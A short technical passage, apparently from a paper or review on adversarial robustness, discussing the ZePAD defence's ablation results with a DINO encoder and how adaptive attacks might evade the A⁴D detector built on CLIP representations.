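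ZePAD's ablation gives another reason for caution. With a DINO encoder on animal photographs, accuracy under attack was 35.5% without a defence and 74.7% with the full ZePAD defence. Adding the extra encoders without adversarial fine-tuning produced about 60% of that gain, raising accuracy to 59.4%. Much of the protection therefore came from networks that the perturbation hadn't been computed for. An attacker with all three encoders and heads could run PGD on the weighted prediction, which is differentiable almost everywhere, and might remove that part of the benefit.

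None of the attacks on A⁴D was label-free or designed to avoid detection. The detector's score depends only on CLIP's image representation, so an attacker who knows the captions could add a penalty on the score to the attack's objective. A targeted label-free attack on the same CLIP encoder may not need the penalty. If the attack gives the altered image the representation of a clean target image, the detector must give both images the same score.
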